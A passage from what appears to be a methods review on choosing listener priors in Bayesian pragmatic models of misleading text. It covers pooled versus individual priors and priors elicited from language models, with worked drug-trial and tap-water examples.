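Their alternative leaves the listener's own prior alone. The listener is unsure only about *b*, the prior that the speaker assumes:

$$P_{L_1}(s, b \mid u) \propto P_{\text{measured}}(s)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s, b)\,P(b)$$

This makes sense for an AI assistant, which may lack the favorable information a reader has about a drug. A reader who is certain that the assistant assumes an even prior expects it to say "some" a quarter of the time when all three trials succeeded. After reading "some", that reader assigns a probability of 0.225/0.315, or 0.71, to all three having succeeded. If the reader thinks the assistant is equally likely to assume the even prior or to share the reader's optimistic one, the probability is 0.78.

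| What the optimistic reader assumes | Belief that all three succeeded | Belief that at least one failed | Threshold verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker shares the measured prior | 0.83 | 0.17 | Not misleading |
| The speaker is equally likely to assume the measured prior or an even one | 0.78 | 0.22 | Not misleading |
| The speaker assumes an even prior | 0.71 | 0.29 | Not misleading |
| The situation has a 0.5 chance of being abnormal, with an even fallback | 0.45 | 0.55 | Misleading |

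With these speaker settings, the reader's belief in the truth stays at or above 0.71, however uncertain they are about the speaker's assumptions. The verdict changes only if the reader's own prior changes.

Cremers and colleagues tested the models on people whose priors they had measured individually. Participants read that Alex was choosing lunch and could buy a sandwich alone or with soup at a discount. The researchers varied the discount to make the soup more or less tempting. Each participant estimated the chance that Alex would also order soup if she ordered the sandwich. They then learned that Alex had answered "The sandwich" when asked what she had ordered, and again estimated the chance that she had ordered soup too.

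The second estimate rose with the first at a slope of 0.49, about eight times the 0.06 that Degen and colleagues found for the probability of "all". Measuring the prior in the same person removes some of the noise that makes a slope look flatter than it is. But participants could see their first answer while giving the second, which may have pulled the two together, and the sentence was also different. Other results vary as much. Cremers and colleagues cite a 2019 thesis by P. R. Javangula in which the slope was 0.79 for priors between 0.30 and 0.80, and a 2021 study by Alexander Schreiber and Edgar Onea in which the prior made essentially no difference.

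In a separate survey, Cremers and colleagues asked 72 people what Alex would say if she had bought both items, and none answered with just "the sandwich". A listener who knew this would conclude that Alex almost certainly had no soup, however tempting the discount. The participants who interpreted her answer relied on their priors much more than real speakers' behaviour would justify, whereas Degen and colleagues' participants relied on the prior less than the standard model predicts.

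The researchers then fitted nine models to both surveys and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better). The standard model scored 659, the fallback model 492 and their own alternative 561. The alternative is easier to defend in theory, but it described people less well than the fallback model, and it fitted best when the listener was assumed to be certain that the speaker used an even prior. The best-fitting starting probability of abnormality was 0.86, compared with 0.5 for the marbles, so a value fitted in one study can't simply be carried over to another.

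Another model, which has no fallback prior, also scored 492. In this model "the sandwich" can mean either the sandwich, perhaps with something else, or *only* the sandwich, and the listener is unsure whether Alex is giving her full order. The fallback model had achieved its score partly by treating "the sandwich and the soup" as taking no more effort to say than "the sandwich", while "only the sandwich" took more. But participants used about 36 characters on average for each of the longer messages. Assigning both longer messages the same effort worsened the fallback model's score to 591, but the ambiguity model's only to 514.

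This is fairly strong evidence that some of the apparent neglect of the prior comes from the meaning of the words. If a reader takes "some" to mean "some but not all", belief in "all three" falls to zero, even for the optimistic reader and without any doubt about the situation.

### Discounting the prior before reading

A listener might also hold prior beliefs loosely whatever the sentence turns out to be. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, describes a work in progress called the Bounded Pragmatic Listener, a version of the Rational Speech Act model for readers with limited memory and attention. One of its limits blends the prior with an even one. With |*W*| states, the formula is equivalent to:

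$$\tilde{P}(s) = m\,P(s) + (1-m)\,\frac{1}{|W|}, \qquad m = \gamma\,\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}$$

Here γ is the credibility of the source, from 0 to 1, and β measures how faithfully the reader preserves detailed beliefs. If a reader has a prior of 0.9 that a claim is true, β is 1 and the source's credibility is 0.6, then *m* is 0.3 and the reader starts from 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. A distrusted source therefore moves even a reader with a firm opinion towards having none.

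With a fully credible source and β at 1, the blend is half and half, the same proportions as in Degen and colleagues' fitted model. If the optimistic reader of the trials used this blend, and the speaker assumed it too, the reader's belief in "all three" would end at 0.44. The sentence does not affect how far this reader discounts the prior, so an ordinary remark from the same source would lead to the same discount.

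Madhyastha tested the model on claims that fact-checkers had rated, including 5,000 statements from LIAR, a collection based on the work of the website PolitiFact. With the blended prior, the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and its rating as true or false was 0.526. Keeping almost all of the original prior lowered it to 0.462. But the ratings record whether the claims were true, and the study did not measure what any reader believed. The priors also came from speakers' records with the same fact-checkers. A simple classifier given those records directly sorted the LIAR statements perfectly, because the records largely revealed the ratings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real readers blend their priors in this way.

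### Why the speaker spoke at all

Even a reader who trusts the measured prior completely may not expect a text to follow it, because the prior describes which situations are common and people tend to mention uncommon ones. Most bananas are yellow, for example, but a person who mentions a banana's colour is quite likely to be talking about one that isn't.

Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022), in *This better be interesting*, tested whether people allow for this. In one experiment, participants read about Liam and his neighbour Rebecca and chose either 21 or 29 to complete a sentence about how many T-shirts he owned. The average guess in an earlier survey was close to 21. People preferred the lower number when Rebecca "thinks that Liam has" that many, but split about evenly when she "announced" it. The higher number was also more popular when Rebecca spoke unprompted than when she was answering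 a question. A larger audience had a modest effect in one experiment and no detectable effect in a later one.

These differences are all small. Across the four experiments, participants chose the higher number between 42% and 55% of the time. The two numbers were not far apart, and every sentence had a narrator whom participants might have expected to report something interesting. Rohde and colleagues also found that roughly three quarters of the answers to the plain survey question were nearer the typical number, while participants completing a sentence chose it only about half the time. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ in form, but it suggests that a plain question, the usual way to elicit a prior, may not measure what people expect to be told.

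In a listener model this belongs in the likelihood, as the probability that the speaker would say anything at all in a given state. If the optimistic reader asked the assistant about the drug, the assistant had to answer whatever the results were, so this probability is the same in every state and doesn't affect the posterior. But if the reader saw the same sentence in an unprompted notification, and thought mixed results were three times as likely as a clean success to prompt one, their belief in "all three" would be 0.61 instead of 0.83, with the same prior and wording. If they thought mixed results were five times as likely to prompt one, it would be just below 0.5.

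An odd remark can also make the listener judge the speaker less rational. He and Kaiser (2025), in *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, compared models in which the listener revises the background assumptions, the estimate of the speaker's rationality, or both. They found that highly informative remarks trigger the extra inferences that earlier work led them to expect, but remarks that tell the listener little do not always do so. In their combined model, lower estimates of the speaker's rationality went with a lower probability that the world is abnormal, perhaps because a listener who attributes an odd remark to the speaker has less need to explain it by an unusual world.

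For the optimistic reader, the verdict depends on whether they attribute the sentence to the assistant's choice of words or to something unusual about the trials. A reader who concludes that the assistant picks at random among true sentences expects "some" half the time when all three trials succeeded, and ends up assigning the truth a probability of 0.83. A reader who gives even odds to something being unusual about the trials ends up at 0.45. A researcher can't distinguish these readers using slider ratings of the trials collected before they read the sentence. The researcher would have to ask them afterward whether anything seemed abnormal, as Degen and colleagues did with the marbles, and also how carefully they thought the assistant had chosen its words.

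## Using the average belief of a population

A researcher who wants to score one sentence for thousands of readers can't ask each of them for slider ratings first, so the usual shortcut is to assume the same pooled prior for everyone. Researchers can get this prior by averaging the beliefs a sample of people report, reusing an opinion survey, or looking up how often things happen in the world.

### Averaging what people report

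Franke and colleagues averaged people's slider responses to get pooled priors for quantities such as the price of a watch. For a single claim, such as the false claim that the town's tap water is unsafe, each person only has to give one probability, so one study can cover many more topics. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, by clicking on a bar running from 0 to 1 within 20 seconds. A researcher could test a listener model on the 600 false claims, starting from the 376 reported beliefs about each, but would still have to write a true text that hints at each claim and supply the text's likelihood ratio.

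The participants were US citizens on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and their median age was 25. The researchers paid 504 people but counted only those who finished all six sessions. Most participants saw the right answers as they went along, which could have changed how they rated later claims, though the researchers found no significant effect. The study therefore gives a good picture of how much people differ, but not of what Americans in general believe.

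Stinson and colleagues wanted to infer which claims were true, and a method that does this well can still produce a poor prior for a listener model. A single person's rating fell on the correct side of 0.5 for about 62% of claims. Averaging 100 ratings per claim raised this to about 75%, and correcting each person's habitual errors before combining the ratings raised it to about 82%. But a reader interprets a text using their own uncorrected beliefs. A prior based on the corrected figures would be much more accurate than those beliefs, and even the plain average is more accurate than the typical person who contributed to it.

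### Reusing an opinion survey

Opinion surveys often have more representative samples, but many record whether respondents think a claim is true, not how probable they think it is. If half the respondents say that the tap water is unsafe, setting the prior at 0.5 treats a share of people as a degree of belief. The same 50% could come from respondents who put the probability at 0.49 and 0.51, or from respondents who put it at 0.1 and 0.9.

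### Using frequencies as a stand-in for beliefs

Data about the world is often easier to find than data about what people believe. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people's beliefs match the world data. They asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far. Their priors were real distributions, including the takings of 5,302 films and the careers of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives. They assumed that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings, applied Bayes' rule, and took the median of the posterior as the best guess. For films, this rule predicts a total about 50% above the current figure.

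The students' median answers were very close to these predictions for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the House, although the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. For pharaohs' reigns, the students' guesses were too high. When the researchers asked 35 others for a typical reign, the median answer was 30 years, while the distribution fitted to the historical records has a median of about 16. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the prior based on the records gives a predicted total of about 17.5 years, and the students' own prior gives about 23.4. People seemed to know the general shape of the distribution but not its scale.

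A match between medians doesn't show that each person holds the matching prior. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a 2008 proposal by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei that each person remembers only about two examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and guesses from those. Averaged over many people, such guesses reproduce the students' answers. Lewandowsky and colleagues' iterated learning experiment gave evidence against this proposal, since individuals' answers followed the full distributions.

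Marcus and Davis (2013) object that the match also depends on how the modeller assumes the question arose. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a friend's favourite line could come from anywhere in a poem, but an online collection of favourite passages shows that people mostly choose the first or last lines. A similar assumption fails for films, which earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days, so no one would have heard a running total of $10 million. In the listener model, assumptions about how the question arose belong to the likelihood. A good match therefore tests the prior and likelihood together, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. Marcus and Davis conclude that researchers need separate evidence of people's priors.

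When surveys ask people directly how common something is, the answers often differ from the true frequency. Americans surveyed by the polling company YouGov estimated on average that 58% of adults in the country are Christian (the true figure was 70%) and that 65% have at least a high school degree (the true figure was 89%). They were much closer on the share who are married (55% against 51%). In a 2025 survey of 3,906 Americans, YouGov again found that people greatly overestimate the size of small groups. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute such errors to general features of how people think. Some of the gap may therefore arise when people turn a belief into a percentage, much as a slider layout pulls answers towards an even split, so a difference between a survey and the census doesn't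 prove that the census is the worse prior.

Using frequencies as the prior assumes that readers already know the facts, so it is least useful where misleadingness matters most. Suppose 2% of towns have unsafe water. A reader who starts at 0.02 and sees the report about daily testing, with its likelihood ratio of 4, ends at 0.08, and the report looks harmless. If a scandal in the next town has raised readers' belief to 0.5, they end at 0.80. Frequencies also depend on what the researcher counts, and for a one-off event there may be nothing to count. The share of drugs that succeed in all three of their trials will be much higher among drugs on sale than among all drugs that companies have tested, and a reader may have either group in mind, or neither.

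### Updating an average is not averaging updates

Using the average belief as the listener model's prior can give the wrong answer even if the average is measured perfectly. Suppose half of a town's readers start with a belief of 0.1 that the water is unsafe and half with 0.9. They all read the report about daily testing and think it is four times as likely if the water is unsafe as if it is safe. Their average belief rises from 0.5 to about 0.64, but a listener model with a prior of 0.5 would end at 0.8.

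| Reader | Belief that the water is unsafe, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical half | 0.10 | 0.31 | +0.21 |
| Convinced half | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| Average of the actual readers | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 |
| One pooled reader | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

The pooled reader's belief moves more than twice as far as the actual readers' beliefs do on average. By the threshold verdict, the report misleads the pooled reader, whose belief goes from undecided to well above 0.5. But no actual reader's belief crosses 0.5, because the sceptics stay below it and the convinced readers were already above it.

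The reason is that Bayes' rule treats the pooled 0.5 as the belief of one person who is unsure which camp is right. With likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1, a sceptic would give the report a probability of 0.13 and a convinced reader would give it 0.37. When the report arrives, the calculation raises the convinced camp's weight from 50% to 74%, and the weighted average of the two camps' updated beliefs, 0.31 and 0.97, is 0.80. But the report hasn't changed how many people in the town are in each camp.

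This is true in general for a single claim. With a likelihood ratio *r* that is the same for everyone, a prior of *p* becomes

$$p' = \frac{r\,p}{1 + (r-1)\,p}$$

This curve bends downwards when *r* is above 1 and upwards when it is below 1. In both cases the pooled reader moves at least as far as the average reader, and the gap grows as people's starting beliefs spread out.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives the same result whether the researcher averages before or after the update, because a shared likelihood ratio adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. For the town, both orders give 0.80. But nobody in the town holds a belief of 0.80, and the readers' mean belief is still 0.64. Stinson and colleagues found that averaging log-odds picks out true claims slightly better than averaging probabilities.

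Using a pooled prior can also hide harm. If 70% of readers start at 0.05 and 30% at 0.4, the pooled prior is 0.155. The text raises it to 0.42, so the threshold verdict is "not misleading". But the 30% who started at 0.4 end at 0.73, so they have come to believe something false.

With several states, pooling can even reverse the direction of the change. For example, the optimistic reader of the drug trials has priors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.90 on zero, one, two and three successes, and a pessimist has the same numbers in the opposite order. As in the original example, the speaker says "some" a quarter of the time when all three trials succeeded. If all three did succeed and the speaker says "some", the optimist's belief in the truth falls from 0.90 to 0.71, and the pessimist's rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Their average falls from 0.46 to 0.37. But the belief of a hypothetical pooled reader,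 whose prior is the average of theirs, rises from 0.46 to 0.56, because much of that reader's doubt was about zero successes, which "some" rules out. Scored with the pooled prior, the sentence therefore seems helpful, even though it lowers the two readers' average belief in the truth.

### Keeping the spread

The simplest remedy is to keep the individual answers and update each one separately. With Stinson and colleagues' ratings, a researcher would run the same short calculation 376 times per claim, and can then use the 376 final beliefs to score the share of readers misled. Individual answers also contain noise from things like hurried clicks, so they will look somewhat more varied than the beliefs behind them.

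When only an average is available, the Dirichlet model that Franke and colleagues fitted to their slider data can supply the spread. If a bin has an average probability of *q*, its standard deviation between people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-q)}{w+1}}$$

With *q* = 0.25 and an estimated concentration *w* of 15.55, the standard deviation is √(0.1875/16.55), or about 0.11. A researcher can draw a few thousand simulated readers from the distribution, update each reader's belief, and look at the results.

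In the trials example, if the average prior is 0.25 for each state, readers one standard deviation either side of the average start at 0.14 and 0.36 on "all three". If they divide the rest of their belief evenly among the other states, they end at 0.06 and 0.17 after "some", compared with 0.11 for the pooled reader. All of them believe that at least one trial failed, so the spread doesn't affect the verdict here. It also matters little for the tap water claim if people's beliefs vary this much around 0.5, because their average belief after the report is 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the pooled reader.

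In the town split into sceptical and convinced halves, beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.4, which requires a concentration of about 0.56 rather than 15.55. Franke and colleagues estimated one concentration for all eight of their everyday items, and people probably disagree less about the temperature of a coffee than about whether to trust the council. Even for those items, the model had trouble with two participants who were almost certain that all 14 marbles would sink. A researcher should therefore collect answers on the topic in question, plot them to see whether they form one cluster or two, and then estimate the concentration from them.

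### How finely to divide the audience

*Subgroup priors* are a compromise in which the researcher divides the audience by something like age, education or trust in the council and uses each group's own average. They help only if the average belief differs between groups. If every age group in the town has as many sceptics as convinced readers, the average for each group is the same 0.5.

Dividing a population into groups helps less than one might expect when group membership only partly predicts belief. Suppose a town is evenly split between people who trust the council and people who distrust it, and that 80% of the first group are sceptics about the unsafe water claim while 80% of the second are convinced. The average prior is 0.26 in the trusting group and 0.74 in the distrusting group. After the report, these become 0.58 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.75, but the true mean is 0.64. The division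 closes less than a third of the gap between the undivided estimate and the true mean. Under the threshold verdict, the report also counts as misleading the trusting group, although four in five of its members end at 0.31.

Smaller groups fit the audience better but leave fewer people to measure in each. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 376 people has a standard error of about 0.015. Dividing those people by three age bands, two sexes and three levels of education gives 18 groups of about 21, and the standard error of each group's average rises to about 0.065. A separate prior is worth having only if a group's true average differs from the overall average by more than that standard error, because otherwise the random error it adds is larger than the error it removes.

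*Partial pooling* avoids an all-or-nothing choice by pulling each group's average towards the overall one, and pulling hardest on small groups. The weight on the group's own average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true group averages, σ is that of the individual ratings and *n* is the number of people in the group. With τ = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and *n* = 21, the weight is 0.70, so a group that averages 0.70 in a population that averages 0.50 gets a prior of 0.64. Partial pooling reduces the random error, but a group that contains two camps still ends up with one number between them. Some researchers instead use language models that imitate survey respondents to fill in groups too small to measure.

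### When one average is enough

A pooled prior is adequate when the audience's starting beliefs are close together. This might be true of doctors who have all read the same guideline on a drug, and surveying a few dozen of them would be enough to check. If their answers have a standard deviation of about 0.1 around a single peak, pooling changes the average final belief by about 0.01, which is less than most of the errors in measuring the prior.

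Using a population's average belief is also reasonable when nobody knows who will read the text, as with a leaflet or a public web page, because other people can at least check a published average. Readers may still disagree with one another, so if the individual answers exist, it is better to update each one separately rather than updating their average.

A reply from an AI assistant has one reader, who chose to ask. People who ask whether their town's water is safe have often heard something that worried them, so even an accurate survey of the whole town would probably underestimate their prior that the water is unsafe.

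## Taking the prior from a language model

A researcher who can't survey the people who will read an assistant's reply can instead prompt a language model, which will quickly and cheaply give a probability for any claim. But it can be hard to know whose belief that probability represents. Asking "How likely is it that the town's tap water is unsafe?" gets the model's own belief, while asking "What chance would a typical resident give that the town's tap water is unsafe?" gets its estimate of human belief, which is what a listener model needs. Most studies of priors from language models measure the model's own belief, and several judge it by its accuracy rather than by how closely it matches what people believe.

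### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask a language model to state a distribution in words. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) does this to get priors for medical prediction models, such as how strongly frequent bathroom visits predict a urinary infection. It asks a model for its best guess at the mean and standard deviation of each effect, repeats the request with 100 rewordings of the instructions, and mixes the 100 bell curves into one prior. On a private dataset that the models could not have seen in training, priors from all three models tested gave more accurate predictions than an uninformative prior. So the models had knowledge about infections, but patients may have different beliefs.

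A researcher can also describe a belief in words and have the model express it as a probability distribution. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model converted descriptions of beliefs about a coin into Beta distributions. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes uncertainty about a proportion. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a larger *a* + *b* means more confidence. The model returned Beta(1, 1), which is flat, for someone with no opinion, and Beta(18, 2) for someone with a strong belief that the coin favours heads.

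The same distributions can describe a reader of the drug example, with the proportion standing for how often the drug succeeds in a trial. The prior on "all three succeeded" is then

$$\frac{a(a+1)(a+2)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)}$$

Beta(1, 1) gives every count, including "all three", a probability of 0.25, which is the even prior of the original example. Beta(18, 2) gives "all three" 0.74. If the speaker says "some" a quarter of the time when all three succeeded, as before, the reader's final belief in the truth is 0.42, and the threshold verdict is "misleading". Beta(1.8, 0.2) has the same average of 0.9 with a tenth of the confidence. It gives "all three" a prior of 0.80 and the reader a final belief of 0.53, so the verdict is "not misleading".

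Language models also misjudge how confident a prior should be, and they differ from one another in how confident their priors are. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that the moderately informative priors from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were often too confident to agree with the data. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked several models for Beta distributions on 25 questions in fields from healthcare to marketing. Llama models gave cautious distributions and GPT models gave more concentrated ones, while Mistral 7B sometimes returned a value of 1,000 or more for the parameter *a*. Overall, the priors differed more between models than between tasks. The choice of model can therefore affect a misleadingness score more than the subject of the text does.

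Selby and colleagues also compared the models with six psychology researchers who had given priors for typical effect sizes and correlations in an earlier study. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the researchers'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric prior with a single hump, and other models put most of the probability near the two extremes. The models are older and six people is a small sample, but this is one of the few direct comparisons between models' stated priors and people's.

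### Reading token probabilities

Before a language model produces its next token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every candidate. If the prompt ends with the claim that the tap water is unsafe and the options "True" and "False", a researcher with access to these probabilities can divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two to get the prior. This takes only one run. The probabilities are also affected by biases unrelated to water, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, reduce that effect by asking each question twice with the options in opposite orders.

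Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, combine many prompts into one estimate. For a true-or-false claim, let *y_i* be the log-odds of "True" on prompt *i*, and δ_i the evidence that the prompt itself supplies. Their model assumes that every *y_i* is a shared prior *u* plus δ_i plus noise. The most probable *u* is then

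$$u = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - \delta_i)}{m + \tau\sigma^2}$$

where *m* is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ sets how strongly the calculation pulls the estimate towards even odds. With many prompts the pull hardly matters, and the estimate is the average log-odds after subtracting the evidence. If three wordings of the tap water claim, none of them containing evidence, gave "True" a probability of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85, the average log-odds would be 1.08, or a prior of about 0.75.

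Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a question with no evidence. They showed small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet to encrypt it. All 26 answers were equally plausible, yet each model had its own clear favourites. The researchers treat *u* as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that the models store a prior or reason by Bayes' rule. Still, the result suggests that if a model is asked about the water in a town it has no information about, its answer may look like a belief about the town but reflect only a habit of the model that readers do not share.

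### Running the chains on a model

Iterated learning, in which each answer sets the next question, can also elicit a language model's prior without asking for a probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran 100 chains of 12 questions on GPT-4. They chose tasks from earlier iterated learning studies with people, including the six everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues used.

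GPT-4's priors resembled the human ones in general shape. For the everyday quantities, the most probable values matched, though the rest of the distribution sometimes differed. Zhu and Griffiths made this comparison by eye because they had only published figures for the human data. They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other answers. For judgements of how strongly a protein switches on a gene, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. When the protein blocked the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. These results are good evidence that GPT-4's priors broadly resemble people's, but weak evidence that the chains recovered the exact prior GPT-4 was using.

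The coin task shows how a chain can mislead a researcher about a model's prior. GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in the next 100, and its prediction set the chance of heads for the following ten. The chains drifted to the extremes, which Zhu and Griffiths read as a prior belief that a proportion is usually near 0 or 1. But a model with a flat prior would produce the same drift if it always named the most probable value, because it would repeat the share of heads it had just seen. After seven heads it would predict 70, the next ten tosses might include nine heads, and once a run had ten heads or none, every later run would be the same. After 12 rounds, roughly two thirds of such chains would be stuck at 0 or 1. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits this task and offers a way to identify whether a model draws its answers at random or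 gives them deterministically. A researcher would need to run such a check before treating a chain's output as a prior.

### Too little spread

The sharpest comparison with people comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), although its main subject was why people use statistics about men and women in their own estimates and then condemn others for doing so. Participants considered a man and a woman who work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. The paper compares 348 people from a 2019 study with 840 runs each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

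People's answers averaged about 78%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. GPT-4o's averaged about 87%, with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points, and Claude's averaged about 93%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The models' answers may be closer to the real proportions for airlines, but a listener model's prior should reflect what readers believe, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

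To see how this affects a misleadingness score, suppose that the man is the pilot and a reader learns, truthfully, that the woman recently spoke to air traffic control. The participants' estimates suggest a median likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of her being the pilot, excluding people who thought that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control. A reader who initially gave the false claim that she is the pilot a probability above 0.2 will therefore end above 0.5. The table assumes that starting beliefs follow a Beta distribution with the average and spread shown.

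| Prior | Average belief that the woman is the pilot | Standard deviation | Share of readers who end above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.16 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.06 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.035 | Under 1% |
| People's average, GPT-4o's spread | 0.22 | 0.06 | 60% |
| People's average, Claude's spread | 0.22 | 0.035 | 71% |

With the models' own priors, the sentence looks far less harmful than it is. In the last two rows, the average is correct and only the spread is wrong. The share of misled readers is then too high, because the average lies just above 0.2 and a narrow distribution puts most readers on the same side of 0.2 as the average. If the average were just below 0.2, narrowing the distribution would make the sentence look safer than it is. Too little spread therefore pushes the share of misled readers towards all or none, and as the spread shrinks,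 the result approaches the one for a single pooled reader.

The models were unlikely to produce the right spread, because 840 runs of nearly the same prompt are like repeated answers from one respondent. The runs vary because of random sampling and small differences in the procedure, which have no particular connection to how much people disagree.

### Sampling many personas

*Persona sampling* is meant to restore the disagreement among readers. The researcher writes descriptions of simulated readers, such as a retired teacher who distrusts the council, and chooses the mix to match the population. The language model then answers as each reader. Together, the answers are supposed to estimate human belief, and the listener model can update each one separately, as it would with real survey responses.

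Using many personas only helps if their descriptions change the model's answers by the right amount. In Selby and colleagues' study, telling models to answer as experts or non-experts had some effect, but telling them to be experts in different branches of psychology had no noticeable effect on their priors. If the descriptions don't change the answers, prompting with a thousand personas is equivalent to asking one respondent.

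A language model may also give the same average belief to every persona who trusts the council. This repeats the error of subgroup priors, because real members of that group disagree with one another. One remedy is to ask the model for the range of answers the group would give and how common each one is. Researchers would still have to check those estimated shares against real people.

If people have answered some of the questions, the simplest way to correct the model is to multiply its odds by whatever factor makes them match people's on those questions. Vitali and Banaji's results show how this can fail. Claude's odds that the man was the pilot were about four times people's. But when the question was which of a man and a woman was the doctor and which was the nurse, Claude gave a probability of 0.64 that the man was the doctor, below people's 0.70. Dividing Claude's odds by four would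 lower that 0.64 to about 0.31. Claude's answer also depended on the order of the questions. It averaged 0.71 when the researchers had first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery and 0.58 when they had not. People's answers averaged 0.73 and 0.67.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further, on survey data is a more flexible correction, because the model can learn different adjustments for different topics and groups. To learn the spread of a group's answers as well as the average, the model has to be trained on their whole distribution. Training it on only the most common answer would make its answers even more uniform. Even a perfect prediction of an agree-or-disagree survey won't show how sure each person is. A model that does well on questions like those in its training data may still do poorly on a drug that no survey has covered, so the test questions should come from topics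 left out of training.

### When the model plays the whole listener

A researcher can skip the separate prior and likelihood by giving the model the text and asking what a reader would now believe. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues test how well models do this. One of their 271 items is the remark "Some places nail them for tax", and the model must judge whether it is true that not all places do. This is the same inference as in the trials example. They read the answer from the probabilities of "True" and "False". The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on items like this one. On hints taken from real conversations, models struggled to do better than chance.

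In a control test, the researchers removed the context or the remark itself, and in many cases the models still picked the implied belief, apparently because they already found it plausible. So a model can give the right final belief from an unseen prior, without interpreting the sentence.

Vitali and Banaji's data show that an unseen error can be large. After learning that the woman had spoken to air traffic control, people put the chance that she was the pilot at 68% on average. GPT-4o's average was 92% and Claude's was 95%, although both had started with a lower probability than people did. In more than 90% of these runs, the models had put the chance of a flight attendant speaking to air traffic control at zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the prior irrelevant. About a quarter of the people did the same. If the man is the pilot, taking only the prior from GPT-4o understates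 how many readers the sentence misleads, while using GPT-4o as the whole listener overstates how firmly they believe the falsehood.

A researcher can easily estimate the model's prior by asking it the same question without the text. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "at least one trial found no benefit" without the sentence and 0.90 with it. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 6, which the researcher could apply to a prior measured in people. This assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule and that it starts from the belief it reported, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

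Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo predict outcomes for invented patients without seeing any real cases, and worked out which effects would have produced those predictions. These implied priors differed from the model's stated priors by 0.15 to 0.39 across five datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum). The implied priors mostly centred on zero, as if the model had not used knowledge that it could state when asked. When the researchers supplied real cases, they could check the model's updating on two datasets, and it roughly followed Bayes' rule on one. The model is old and the task is far from reading a sentence, so the size of the gap won't carry over to scoring text, but the result is still a reason to test a stated prior against the model's behaviour.

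### A listener that already knows the truth

A language model may have read the trial reports. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.98 that all three trials succeeded and splits the remaining 0.02 evenly among the other outcomes. Hearing the assistant say "some" lowers that belief only to 0.95, so the sentence looks harmless. The undecided reader in the original example ends with a belief of 0.11 that all three succeeded. Scores from such a model would partly measure how well its training data covered the topic, and well-documented topics would look safest.

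People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's predictions were more accurate than people's. They suggest using models' priors as stand-ins for human ones when planning research. That may be reasonable for film lengths, but a listener's prior taken from a model can miss people's mistaken beliefs, as one taken from real-world frequencies can.

A natural remedy is to ask the model what people believe. Pharaohs' reigns are a good test of this too. A model asked for the estimate that Griffiths and Tenenbaum's students gave should answer about 30 years, and one that answers with the historical 16 is giving its own estimate instead. Passing would show that the model can keep its own estimate out of its answer in at least one case, though the students' estimate might also have been in its training data.

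Another option is to hide the facts by giving the drug an invented name, but models can sometimes recognise a case anyway. When Selby and colleagues showed three models a single row from each of 11 datasets, with the column names removed, GPT-3.5 identified six of the datasets and Gemini 1.5 Pro five. An invented name also removes whatever real readers have heard about the drug, which is part of the prior the researcher wanted. A model trained before the trials finished can't know their results, but this only works for recent events. The most reliable option is to take the prior from people and use the model only for the likelihood, though the researcher then still has to recruit people.

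### A listener that shares the writer's assumptions

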